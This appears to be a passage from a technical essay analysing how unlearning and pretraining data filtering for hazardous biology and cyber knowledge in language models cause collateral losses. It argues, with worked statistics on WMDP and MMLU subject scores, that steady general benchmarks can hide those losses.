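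Ren and colleagues, several of whom also worked on WMDP, regard this as a good result. They worried that a developer could make a model more capable and present the higher benchmark score as a gain in safety. That is hard to do with WMDP, because extra capability makes the safety score worse. But a developer can get a better safety score by training a weaker model or damaging a good one. The retention check guards against this when the damage is general. These figures are also correlations among unaltered models, so they are weak evidence about an altered one.

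Later results from much smaller comparisons fit the same pattern. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Nova Premier beat another Amazon model, Nova Pro, on all four weapons-related datasets, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives WMDP chemistry scores for a group of recent models, ranging from 58.6% to 78.2%. GLM-5.3 scored highest, with Kimi K3 close behind. Beam scored 62.4%, which its developers describe as limited capability. After correction for guessing, that score is equivalent to knowing about half the answers. The developers also caution that accuracy on the test measures how much of the tested knowledge a model can recover, and does not measure its safeguards or show that it could help make a working weapon. Beam's score is well below GLM-5.3's, but the two scores alone can't show whether Beam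 lost hazardous chemistry knowledge, never learned it, or is a weaker model overall.

Even deliberate filtering can be hard to detect by comparing different models' hazard scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Bio scores for four models. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 86.3%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, and Code World Model, a coding model, scored 78.1%. From these scores alone, one would guess that the coding model was the one with the biosecurity filter. Even if OpenAI published the score of an otherwise identical unfiltered model, a lower score for the filtered model would not show whether attackers or virologists had lost more.

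## How large a loss a steady general-knowledge score can hide

Premise 2 is that if a model's general score stays steady, the model hasn't lost much knowledge in any area. Developers rely on this premise to rule out that the removal was too broad, which they can't do with the hazard score.

The WMDP project's own results contradict the premise. In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported MMLU scores by subject for two models, before and after unlearning with the early version of their method.

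| MMLU questions | Number | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 14,042 | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| Virology | 166 | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| Computer security | 100 | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College biology | 144 | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |

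Unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's overall score by only 1.5 points, which most people would call steady, but its virology score fell to slightly below chance. Before unlearning, it could answer a little over a third of the virology questions without guessing. Yi-34B lost 3.9 points overall and 38 points on computer security. After correction for guessing, the share of computer security questions it could answer fell from about 79% to 28%.

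Li and colleagues deserve credit for reporting these falls openly. They write that their method "unlearns too much", and they return to the problem in their conclusion. They attribute it to using Wikitext as the retain set, which doesn't let the method determine exactly which knowledge to keep, and they encourage others to try the subject-specific retain sets they had collected. They also describe the lost material as introductory virology, which their colour scheme marks green, meaning that a developer should preserve it.

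These details are easy to miss. The main results table has only the WMDP, overall MMLU and MT-Bench scores, and according to the abstract the method maintains general capabilities "in areas such as biology and computer science". On the two college subjects, that claim holds up well for Zephyr-7B but less well for Yi-34B, which lost 15 points on college computer science. A virologist who read only the abstract and the main table would have no reason to suspect that either model had lost virology knowledge.

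### How averaging hides a loss

Each subject counts towards the overall MMLU score in proportion to its size. If subject s has nₛ questions and its score changes by Δₛ points, then

change in MMLU = Σ (nₛ/14,042) · Δₛ

Zephyr-7B's fall of 29.5 points on virology is easy to miss in its overall MMLU score, because virology has only 166 questions, or 1.18% of the test. (The percentages in the table match this count, since 52.4% and 22.9% are 87 and 38 right answers out of 166.) The fall lowers the overall score by 0.0118 × 29.5, or about 0.35 points. Some evaluators average the 57 subject scores instead, which weights every subject equally and raises the effect to 0.52 points.

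A model can lose at most 75 points on a subject, by falling from a perfect score to guessing. Forgetting all the virology it knew would therefore lower its overall MMLU score by at most 0.89 points. For computer security the limit is 0.53 points.

The same arithmetic gives the largest loss that a one-point fall in MMLU could conceal, assuming that no other subject improved.

| Group of subjects | Questions | Share of MMLU | Largest average fall behind a one-point drop |
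|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 100 | 0.7% | No limit |
| Virology | 166 | 1.2% | No limit |
| All five biology subjects | 855 | 6.1% | 16 points |
| All five medicine and health subjects | 1,239 | 8.8% | 11 points |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | 9 points |

A steady overall score on MMLU offers some assurance about large areas such as medicine, because widespread, severe damage to medical knowledge would noticeably lower it. It offers more assurance about law, since professional law is the test's largest subject. It offers none about the knowledge that biosafety officers and malware analysts rely on.

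In an appendix, Li and colleagues report using their method to unlearn whole MMLU subjects from Zephyr-7B. When they removed law, accuracy on the law questions fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, and overall MMLU accuracy fell noticeably, from 58.6% to 50.8%. The damage had also spread to other subjects. When they removed physics, accuracy on the physics questions fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, which is below chance, but overall accuracy fell only to 56.6%, which they describe as "almost unchanged". When they removed economics, the model lost 31 points on the economics questions and 2.5 points on MMLU.

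Most of the fall in the overall score comes from outside the subjects at risk, so it is a poor measure of the damage to them. Zephyr-7B's 1.5-point fall amounts to about 210 fewer right answers. Virology accounts for 49 of them, computer security for 13, and the two college subjects for 4. The remaining 145 or so come from the other 53 subjects, including history, law and mathematics, where the model lost about one point on average.

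Ranking models by their MMLU scores can even reverse the order in which a professional would rank them. Li and colleagues' own method left Zephyr-7B with 57.0% on MMLU, while two other methods, LLMU and SSD, left it with 45.2% and 41.5%. But on virology, LLMU and SSD left the model at about 40%, and Li and colleagues' method left it at 22.9%. A virologist who chose among the three models by MMLU score would therefore have picked the one with the lowest virology score. LLMU and SSD are not better methods overall, though, because they also removed much less hazardous knowledge.

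Tuning can make this worse. Unlearning methods have settings, such as the weight on the retain term, and researchers search for values that lower WMDP while keeping MMLU high. Damage to virology lowers MMLU by only a third of a point, and it probably helps lower the WMDP score because the subject overlaps with WMDP's biology questions. The search will therefore tend to favor settings that concentrate the damage in small subjects near the target, even if no one intends it.

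### Which subjects the check includes

Researchers can avoid the averaging by reporting subjects separately, as Li and colleagues did. What they find then depends heavily on which subjects they choose. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues are a good example because the researchers explained their choice.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, in a stage called annealing, included more scientific and instructional text. For the models trained on filtered data, they repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

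The researchers built the blocklist by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract 6,178 technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million out of 410 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining documents the same way, but in the annealing stage it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which restored roughly half of them and reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

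O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and a random sample of their blocklist includes ordinary medical terms such as "immunosuppressive therapies", "microcephaly" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. A guide to caring for bone-marrow transplant patients could easily contain two of these. To train the classifier, the researchers had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it put only about 11% of them in the target category. If that share held for everything the strong filter removed from the pretraining text, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents were outside that category. This is an extrapolation from one model's labels, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that better engineering can improve the filters, but it suggests that the filter removed a lot of legitimate knowledge from the training data.

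The retention scores barely changed. MMLU was 44.92% without filtering, 43.21% with the strong filter and 44.82% with the weak one. The paper's headline measure averages MMLU with three other benchmarks: PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects; LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage; and HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. This average was 56.05% without filtering, 55.53% with the strong filter and 57.88% with the weak one.

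None of the three additional benchmarks is meant to test biology, so they dilute a loss further. Virology makes up 1.2% of MMLU but only 0.3% of the four-way average, so a fall in virology like Zephyr-7B's would lower that average by 0.09 points. The average can also rise for reasons unrelated to the filter's target. Nearly all of the weak-filter model's gain comes from a seven-point rise on LAMBADA, which is enough to cancel a seven-point fall on all of MMLU.

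O'Brien and colleagues also reported separate scores for two parts of MMLU: MMLU-No-Bio, which covers 53 subjects, and MMLU-HSC-Bio, which has the 454 questions on high-school and college biology.

Virology and medical genetics, with 266 questions between them, are in neither part. Leaving them out is reasonable because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. A filter that works should reduce what the model knows about the topics it targets, and a score that included these subjects would mix that intended loss with any loss of knowledge worth keeping.

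But for the same reason, a professional's loss would probably appear first in these subjects. Developers can use a retention check without them to see whether cell biology and ecology survived, but they would learn very little about whether a biosafety officer can still use the model. Applying the same rule to Li and colleagues' table removes the virology row and leaves college biology as the only biology score for Zephyr-7B. The model went from 94 right answers to 93 on that test, so the unlearning would look almost perfectly precise.

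The problem is different for clinicians because MMLU-No-Bio still contains anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional medicine and the other health subjects. These make up about a tenth of its 13,322 questions, so a five-point loss across all of them would lower the score by half a point. The name is also easy to misread, since a doctor would consider these subjects related to biology. In the main text of the conference version, O'Brien and colleagues describe the other part as MMLU's biology splits, and they mention only in an appendix that it excludes virology.

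There is no set rule for which subjects belong in a retention check. Li and colleagues, for example, treated the MMLU subjects physics, law and economics as knowledge to keep in one experiment and knowledge to remove in another. Steady biology scores are therefore hard to interpret without a list of the subjects they cover.

### How precise the subject scores are

Breaking MMLU into subjects gives less precise scores, because each subject has fewer questions. The 144 college biology questions are a sample of all the questions one could ask on the subject, and another sample would have given somewhat different results.

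For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the scores before and after unlearning came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Zephyr-7B's score on 144 college biology questions fell from 65.3% to 64.6%. The standard error of that difference is 5.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±11 points. The measured loss of 0.7 points is therefore compatible with anything from a true loss of nearly 12 points to a true gain of about 10. The steady score is weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge of college biology.

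This calculation is too pessimistic, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. Some questions are easy and some are hard, and with separate sets, one version might get more of the easy ones by luck. That can't happen when the questions are identical. What matters then is how many answers changed. Let b be the share of questions that the model got right before and wrong after, and c the share it got wrong before and right after. The loss is d = b − c, and its standard error is

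√( (b + c − d²)/n )

Questions the model got right both times or wrong both times don't count toward b or c. Suppose six college biology answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. The net loss is one question, as in the table, and the 95% interval shrinks to about ±4.5 points. If 20 answers went one way and 19 the other, the net loss is still one question, but the interval is ±8.5 points. The model would also have lost 20 answers it used to get right, which matters to anyone who relied on them. The overall scores before and after removal are the same in both cases, so only the question-by-question results can distinguish them.

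A developer might reasonably want to know about a loss of three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% confidence level, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 7.85 · (b + c − d²)/d²

questions, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the standard factor for these two requirements. With d = 0.03, the answer depends heavily on how many results changed.

| Comparison | Questions needed to detect a three-point loss |
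|---|---|
| Paired, 10% of results change | about 860 |
| Paired, 20% of results change | about 1,740 |
| Unpaired, with a score near 65% | about 4,040 |

No single biology, medical or security subject in MMLU has close to this many questions. The five biology subjects together have 855, which is just about enough in the most favourable case, but pooling them brings back the averaging problem. Computer security has 100 questions. If 10% of the results changed, an evaluator could reliably detect only losses of at least eight or nine points there.

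Sampling error is too small to account for the large falls. Even when the scores before and after removal are treated as independent samples, the margin of error is about ±10 points for Zephyr-7B's 29.5-point loss on virology and about ±12 for Yi-34B's 38-point loss on computer security. Zephyr-7B's 13-point loss on computer security is less certain, since its margin, calculated the same way, is nearly ±14. Subjects with so few questions can therefore reveal a very large loss but not a moderate one, which is what a more careful removal would probably cause.

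With 14,042 questions, the full MMLU is much more precise, and the unpaired interval for a change in score is about ±1.2 points. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points, which is outside that range and is about 9% of the unfiltered model's score after correction for guessing. If the entire drop came from the biology, medicine and health subjects, scores on them would have fallen by more than 11 points on average.

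That reading would be too confident, because the interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models trained on slightly different text will differ for many reasons, and O'Brien and colleagues list only one model for each filter. (Repeating the pretraining runs, which were done under a $476,000 computing contract, would not have been trivial.) Their results show some signs of this noise. A gentler filter, which used the classifier in both stages, produced a lower MMLU score than the weak filter did, 43.91% against 44.82%. The unfiltered baseline scores 44.92% in one table and 45.70% in another, and its two LAMBADA scores are almost five points apart. The 1.7-point fall may be real damage from the filter or partly an accident of training, and the MMLU scores aren't enough to tell which.

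### Errors in the virology questions

The calculations so far assume that MMLU's answer key is right, but for virology it is often wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. The key gave the wrong answer to about a third of the virology questions, and others were unclear or had more than one correct option.

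Gema and colleagues suspect that someone introduced many of the wrong answers when converting material from the original sources, mostly a virology textbook. They estimate an error rate of 6.49% across all of MMLU, so virology is exceptional, but other subjects are also doubtful for a retention check. More than 20% of the college chemistry questions they checked had errors, as did more than 10% of those on human aging. Judging the questions takes some discretion, and the experts agreed less closely on virology than on chemistry or formal logic. Virology's error rate is still very high, even with a generous allowance for disagreement.

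Errors in the answer key can't have caused Zephyr-7B's collapse on virology, because the same key was used to score the model before and after unlearning. But the errors do shrink the range in which a loss can show up. Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors.

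Suppose a test has 100 four-option virology questions, of which 43 are sound, 33 have the wrong answer in the key and 24 have some other fault. A model that knows virology perfectly gets all 43 sound questions right. It gets none of the 33 wrongly keyed ones, because it chooses the true answer and the key lists a different one. If it gets credit for half of the remaining 24, it scores 55%. If a developer then removes all of the model's virology knowledge, it guesses throughout and scores 25%. Guessing raises its score on the wrongly keyed questions from zero to about eight. Its total falls by 30 points, compared with the 75 it would lose if every question were sound.

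A strong model's virology scores can range from about 25% to about 60%, and losing all its virology knowledge would lower its MMLU score by around 0.4 points. Losing a third of that knowledge would lower its virology score by 10 or 12 points, which is about the unpaired sampling error for 166 questions. Zephyr-7B's fall in virology score from 52.4% to 22.9% covers nearly the whole available range.

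The compressed range also makes models look more alike than they are. In Li and colleagues' table, GPT-4 beats the unaltered Yi-34B by 10.5 points on MMLU as a whole (83.4% to 72.9%), but by only 1.6 points on virology (58.2% to 56.6%). Errors in the questions can also change rankings. One version of Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on all the virology questions but tied for first on those without errors.

Gema and colleagues published their checked questions as MMLU-Redux, so evaluators can partly fix this problem by scoring a model on only the sound ones. But that leaves just 43 virology questions, and with so few, the unpaired interval for a change in score is about ±13 points for a model scoring around 90%.

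### Strong models and weak models

The remaining questions are exam questions, and the best models answer nearly all of the sound ones correctly. If 6.49% of MMLU is faulty, a model that knew every answer would score about 93.5%, plus any points it gained on the faulty questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% in 2025, and more capable models have appeared since. Such high scores usually worry people who want to compare new models, because they leave little room for improvement.

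A steady MMLU score can hide a large loss because a model may know far more than the exam tests. This problem is less obvious in a retention check, since a model scoring 90% has plenty of room to fall. A hypothetical model might know nearly all of the virology in an undergraduate course and also much of what a specialist knows, such as how particular mutations affect a vaccine or how long a viral vector remains in the body. If a filter removed only the specialist material, the MMLU score would not change, but the model would lose what made it worth consulting for someone who passed the undergraduate exam years ago.

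Small research models have the opposite limitation. The unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment scored 44.92% on MMLU, so it could answer only about 27% of the questions without guessing. The researchers trained their models just far enough to reach 50% on WMDP-Bio, used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments, and state that the models can't compete with other open models of similar size. This was a sensible way to study whether filtered models resist attempts to put the knowledge back. It provides little evidence about experts' losses, because a model that misses most exam questions can't have been much use to an expert even before filtering. If the unfiltered model had almost no specialist knowledge, the loss would be close to zero whatever the filter did. The models in Anthropic's filtering experiment had the same limitation.

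Losses in more capable models could therefore be much larger. The two models that Li and colleagues altered fit this pattern. Zephyr-7B started at 63% on computer security and lost 13 points. Yi-34B, about five times the size, started at 84% and lost 38, ending below the smaller model. After correction for guessing, Zephyr-7B lost about a third of its computer security knowledge and Yi-34B nearly two thirds. Two models can't establish a trend, and some of the difference may come from the settings, because the researchers tuned the method separately for each model, with a retain weight of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. But a malware analyst would have had good reason to choose Yi-34B before the unlearning, and would then have lost much more than a user of Zephyr-7B.

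## Damage to knowledge close to what was removed

Premise 3 is that removal leaves adjacent knowledge intact. Most of the published evidence on unlearning contradicts this. Filtering has done better in the neighbouring fields that researchers tested, but those fields were rarely closest to the target.

The falls in virology and computer security scores are one sign that the effects of unlearning spread. The effects also spread when Li and colleagues unlearned law, a subject unrelated to weapons, from Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on MMLU's questions about jurisprudence, the theory of law, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Corrected for guessing, the share it could answer fell from about 62% to 10%. The 108 jurisprudence questions account for only 0.3 of the 7.8 points that the model lost on MMLU as a whole. The overall loss was much smaller when they unlearned physics or economics, so the spread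 depends on the subject removed.

### Why damage spreads

A model uses many of the same parameters for virology and general biology, because both involve proteins, cells and replication. When an unlearning method changes those parameters to impair the model's handling of virology, its handling of other biology changes too. The choice of forget set makes this worse, because the biology set consists of whole research papers, which contain plenty of ordinary science. RMU pushes the activations of every token in those papers away from their original values.

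For gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, one can write the effect down. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training: it moves the parameters in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Write θ for the parameters, η for the size of the step, and ℓ_f and ℓ_a for the model's prediction error on forget-set text and on adjacent text. After one small step:

- θ_new = θ + η·∇ℓ_f
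- change in ℓ_a ≈ η·(∇ℓ_a · ∇ℓ_f)

Each gradient ∇ℓ lists how much the error changes with each parameter. The product of the two gradients is large and positive if the same parameters matter to both texts in the same way. In that case, training on one text would also have improved the model's predictions of the other. So the subjects that help a model learn virology are the ones most at risk when a developer removes virology from it. RMU has a different objective, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but it also changes parameters that the model needs for text on related subjects.

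Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found signs of this overlap. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and identified the 100,000 parameters to which its predictions were most sensitive for each kind of text. WMDP's forget texts shared 12 percentage points more of these parameters with ordinary bioscience or programming text than with Wikipedia. They think this may explain why few methods preserve the model's performance on adjacent text, but they don't claim to have shown this.

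Filtering works differently. The model never learns what only the discarded documents contained, but filtering doesn't disturb anything it has already learned. If a harmless fact appears in m documents, and the filter discards each independently with probability q, the chance that no copy survives is qᵐ. When q is 0.8, a fact disappears 51% of the time if it appears in three documents, and about 0.1% of the time if it appears in 30. Textbook facts are therefore fairly safe, but specialist facts are at risk because they appear in few documents, often next to the terms that trigger a filter. Real losses would probably be larger, since a filter tends to flag documents on the same topic together, and a model usually learns a fact only after training on it several times.

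### How unlearning damage falls off with distance

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning reaches. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten well-separated topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 forget sets separately and tested the model on three layers of text: the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other topics. They call damage to the forget set intended and damage to the other two layers collateral.

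They mainly measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. They divided the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. They tested three unlearning methods on two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, and the average damage always shrank with distance from the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the ratios were 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other text about the same topic and 2.42 on text about other topics.

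A model can predict a text badly and still answer questions about it, so Su and colleagues also wrote closed-book multiple-choice questions from the passages. They used these questions only to test gradient ascent on Llama, and the perplexity ratios for this test differ slightly from those above.

| Layer | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
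| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The model lost 9.3 points on the passages targeted for removal, 3.6 on neighbouring passages and 2.9 on unrelated ones (the last figure comes from unrounded scores). The unintended losses were therefore about 40% and 30% of the intended loss. Perplexity makes this collateral damage look much worse than it is for someone who only needs the model to pick the right option.

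These results support only part of the case against premise 3. Gradient ascent has no retain term to limit the damage, and it hurt distant topics almost as much as near ones, so a general test would detect some of the harm. The other two methods did less collateral damage, but they also removed less, raising perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%. The topics also came from Wikipedia, and a biosafety officer's knowledge may be closer to WMDP's forget set than one Wikipedia passage is to another on the same topic.

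### Questions next to the forget set

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested knowledge much closer to the hazardous material. They used the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and released. They took five keywords from each of 200 samples in the biology forget set and had a language model write a harmless open-ended question based on each keyword. Another model then discarded questions that were badly formed or that the forget set could help answer, leaving 105 of the 1,000.

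A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 after it, and the share of answers with the lowest grade rose from zero to 45.7%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, and its scores on two other general tests, ARC-easy and TruthfulQA, were practically unchanged. The unlearned model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, which was one of the questions.

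If anything, the selection of questions makes the damage look smaller. Ko and colleagues think they had to drop so many questions because the forget set is full of harmless science, which overlaps with harmless questions. A virologist may care about that science, and the unlearned model probably handles it worse than anything covered by the 105 remaining questions. But a low grade doesn't always mean the model has lost the fact, since some answers were malformed.

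Ko and colleagues also report that the unlearned model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of another group of questions, but the figure is this high because they chose questions the model had already failed. They trained a second model to find questions the unlearned model would fail, kept those it failed completely, and narrowed these to a varied set of 75. The search shows that there are many harmless questions the original model answers well and the unlearned one can't, but it doesn't show how often a user would run into one.

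The problem isn't limited to RMU. Ko and colleagues used three other methods to unlearn 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons from Mistral-7B. With a method called NPOGD, which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, the average grade on 161 adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to 3.7, while MMLU went from 53.5% to 53.6%. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed this damage, though the MT-Bench conversation score did fall, from 6.7 to 6.0. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar gaps in models that handle images as well as text. It suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons might make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, but doesn't test this.

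### Models whose hazard score did not change

Ataee and Triantafillou's framework, TRIAGE, looks inside the model as well as at its answers. It compares three collections of text: forget text, adjacent text that the model should keep, and generic text from Wikipedia. For each collection C, it measures how sensitive the model's prediction error ℓ is to every parameter θᵢ, and then how much unlearning changed those sensitivities:

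- Fᵢ(C) = the average over texts in C of (∂ℓ/∂θᵢ)²
- shift(C) = ‖F_before(C) − F_after(C)‖ / ‖F_before(C)‖ × 100%

If unlearning were well aimed, the shift would be large on forget text and small on the other two.

On Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models tested, three related methods called NPO, SimNPO and DPO left WMDP accuracy almost unchanged, at about 83% on biology and 61% on cybersecurity. The unaltered model scored 81.5% and 60.1%, but methods that barely changed the model produced the same small rise. The usual pair of scores showed no effect from NPO, SimNPO and DPO, but the sensitivities on adjacent biology and programming text shifted by 10% to 17%, compared with about 0.03% for the methods that barely changed the model. The sensitivities on generic text hardly moved.

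Ataee and Triantafillou caution against calling this hidden damage to professional knowledge. A shift shows that the model processes the text differently, but the model may have lost knowledge, suppressed it, or rerouted it with no effect on behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the gap in sensitivity between forget and adjacent text with the same gap in test accuracy across 12 methods, and the two were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.13). On Qwen3-32B, accuracy on adjacent questions was also the same as for the barely touched models. So for these three models, the result is a reason to test further, but it doesn't show that a malware analyst or virologist would notice any difference.

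The Llama-3.1-8B results are more useful for judging real losses because the hazard score did fall for that model. Ataee and Triantafillou used three MMLU subjects to measure adjacent knowledge. They report that RMU reduced accuracy on these subjects by 27.9% in relative terms, but the underlying scores are all multiples of 2.5 or 5 points, which suggests samples of only about 40 biology and 20 security questions. Their counts for the complete subjects are a better guide. The first row covers three methods that left the model almost unchanged.

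| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | College biology (of 144) | Virology (of 166) | Computer security (of 100) | Whole MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 70% | 43–44% | 111–113 | 88–90 | 79–82 | 66–67% |
| DPO | 64% | 39% | 108 | 88 | 70 | 65% |
| NPO | 53% | 28% | 110 | 89 | 58 | 63% |
| SimNPO | 50% | 27% | 110 | 84 | 48 | 61% |
| RMU | 33% | 26% | 107 | 81 | 58 | 64% |
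| Adaptive-RMU | 27% | 26% | 102 | 52 | 32 | 60% |

Premise 3 fails in computer security. Every method in the table that lowered the cybersecurity hazard score also lowered the computer security score, four of the five by more than 20 points. RMU lowered the computer security score while lowering MMLU by only about two points.

The table's biology results include some of the best evidence for the premise. After RMU cut the biology hazard score by more than half, the model answered about eight fewer of the 166 virology questions correctly. NPO cut the hazard score by 17 points with no drop in correct virology answers. Faulty answer keys make small virology losses hard to detect, but a collapse like Zephyr-7B's would have been visible. Such a collapse did appear with Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU that pushed the hazard score almost to chance.

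But the damage shows when the model has to predict text instead of choosing an option. After NPO, its perplexity on adjacent text rose by a factor of roughly 10³⁰, about as much as on the forget text, while its perplexity on Wikipedia hardly changed. Ataee and Triantafillou treat such numbers only as orders of magnitude, but this one is far beyond the range in which a model can still write. A virologist who asked this model to draft a paragraph would probably get nothing usable, even though it picks as many right answers as before. After RMU, perplexity on adjacent text rose by a factor of about 100.

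Damage also depends on the model. RMU had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr-7B it disturbed adjacent text at least as much as the forget text. A developer can't assume that a method that left virology intact in one model will do the same in another.

Some of the lost knowledge is still in the model. Ataee and Triantafillou trained the RMU version of Llama further on 50 forget-set documents, and accuracy on their small samples of adjacent knowledge returned to its original level. WMDP accuracy also recovered, rising from 33% to 69% on biology. This kind of further training therefore can't restore the knowledge lawful users lost without also restoring the hazardous knowledge.

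### Whether better retain sets help

Li and colleagues blamed their method's damage on its general retain set. Defenders of unlearning can argue that a retain set closer to the target would prevent most of the damage, but when Li and colleagues tried this, they found that such text also tends to restore the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

Ko and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a Mistral model already unlearned with a method called LLMU. They trained it on the harmless questions it had failed. Its average grade on adjacent questions recovered from 3.5 to over 7, but it also began giving harmful answers again, to 10% of harmful prompts with one training objective and 90% with another.

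They then repeated the unlearning with the failed questions in the retain set. Over three rounds, the grade on adjacent questions rose from 3.5 to 6.1, fell to 2.4, then rose to 4.7, with no harmful answers. The first-round gain overstates the improvement, because 100 of the adjacent questions were in the retain set. Each time they searched again, they found new questions that the model failed, with average grades of about 1.1. This was one method with a small retain set of 817 samples, so a larger and better-chosen set might do more. But the results don't support the claim that subject-specific retain sets solve the problem.

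A developer might do better by working out in advance which knowledge is at risk. Su and colleagues tried to predict collateral damage from the texts alone, before any unlearning. They expressed the damage as a ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on other text) / log(perplexity ratio on forget set)

A ρ of 0 means that the model lost nothing on the other text, and a ρ of 1 means that it lost as much there as on the target. For gradient ascent on Llama, their average results give a ρ of about 0.8 for text on the same topic and 0.5 for text on other topics. Their prediction models explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in ρ for a topic kept out of training, and the most useful predictor was the relationship between the two texts, such as how close they were in meaning. If this carries over to hazardous subjects, the people whose work most resembles the forget set should expect the largest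 losses, and a developer could add text from their fields to the retain set before starting.

### Filtering and neighbouring fields

The corresponding reply for filtering is that a finer filter discards less harmless text, and the evidence for this is stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring field to protect. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages.

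Their classifier marks the medical tokens. Training then either leaves these tokens out of what the model learns to predict or replaces them with a placeholder. The rest of the document stays. A page about cell biology that mentions a drug in passing would therefore lose a few words, whereas a document filter would have to keep or drop the whole page.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured how well each model predicted medical articles and biology preprints. When the two methods did equal damage to medicine, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology. So document filtering, which both Anthropic and O'Brien and colleagues used, removed some skill in biology that token filtering would have preserved.

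At the largest size, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but Rathi and Radford saw "no noticeable degradation" on MMLU's biology, other science and non-science questions. Token filtering removed more of the targeted knowledge than document filtering did. In predicting medical text, the largest token-filtered model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

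This is good evidence that a precise filter can remove one field and spare a related one, but weaker evidence about the most closely related fields. Rathi and Radford counted MMLU's virology, anatomy and medical genetics questions as medicine, so they intended scores on those to fall. That makes sense when medicine is the target, but the remaining biology is further from the filter's boundary than a biosafety officer's work would be from the boundary of a bioweapons filter. The models were also small, so they had little specialist biology to lose. Rathi and Radford say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to study actual dangerous capabilities.

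Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found an even cleaner separation in models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They trained models of up to three billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the average prediction error by no more than 0.008 nats (the unit of this error measure). On viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models with 650 million parameters was 0.36 to 0.44 nats, around fifty times as large. The largest filtered model was slightly better than the unfiltered one at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

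This case is unusually favourable for two reasons. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could sort viral from non-viral proteins far more reliably than anyone can sort dangerous from harmless paragraphs. Training on viral proteins had also hardly improved the unfiltered models' performance on non-viral ones, so removing the viral proteins could do little damage. Virology and immunology texts have much more in common, so removing virology texts is more likely to damage a model's knowledge of immunology.

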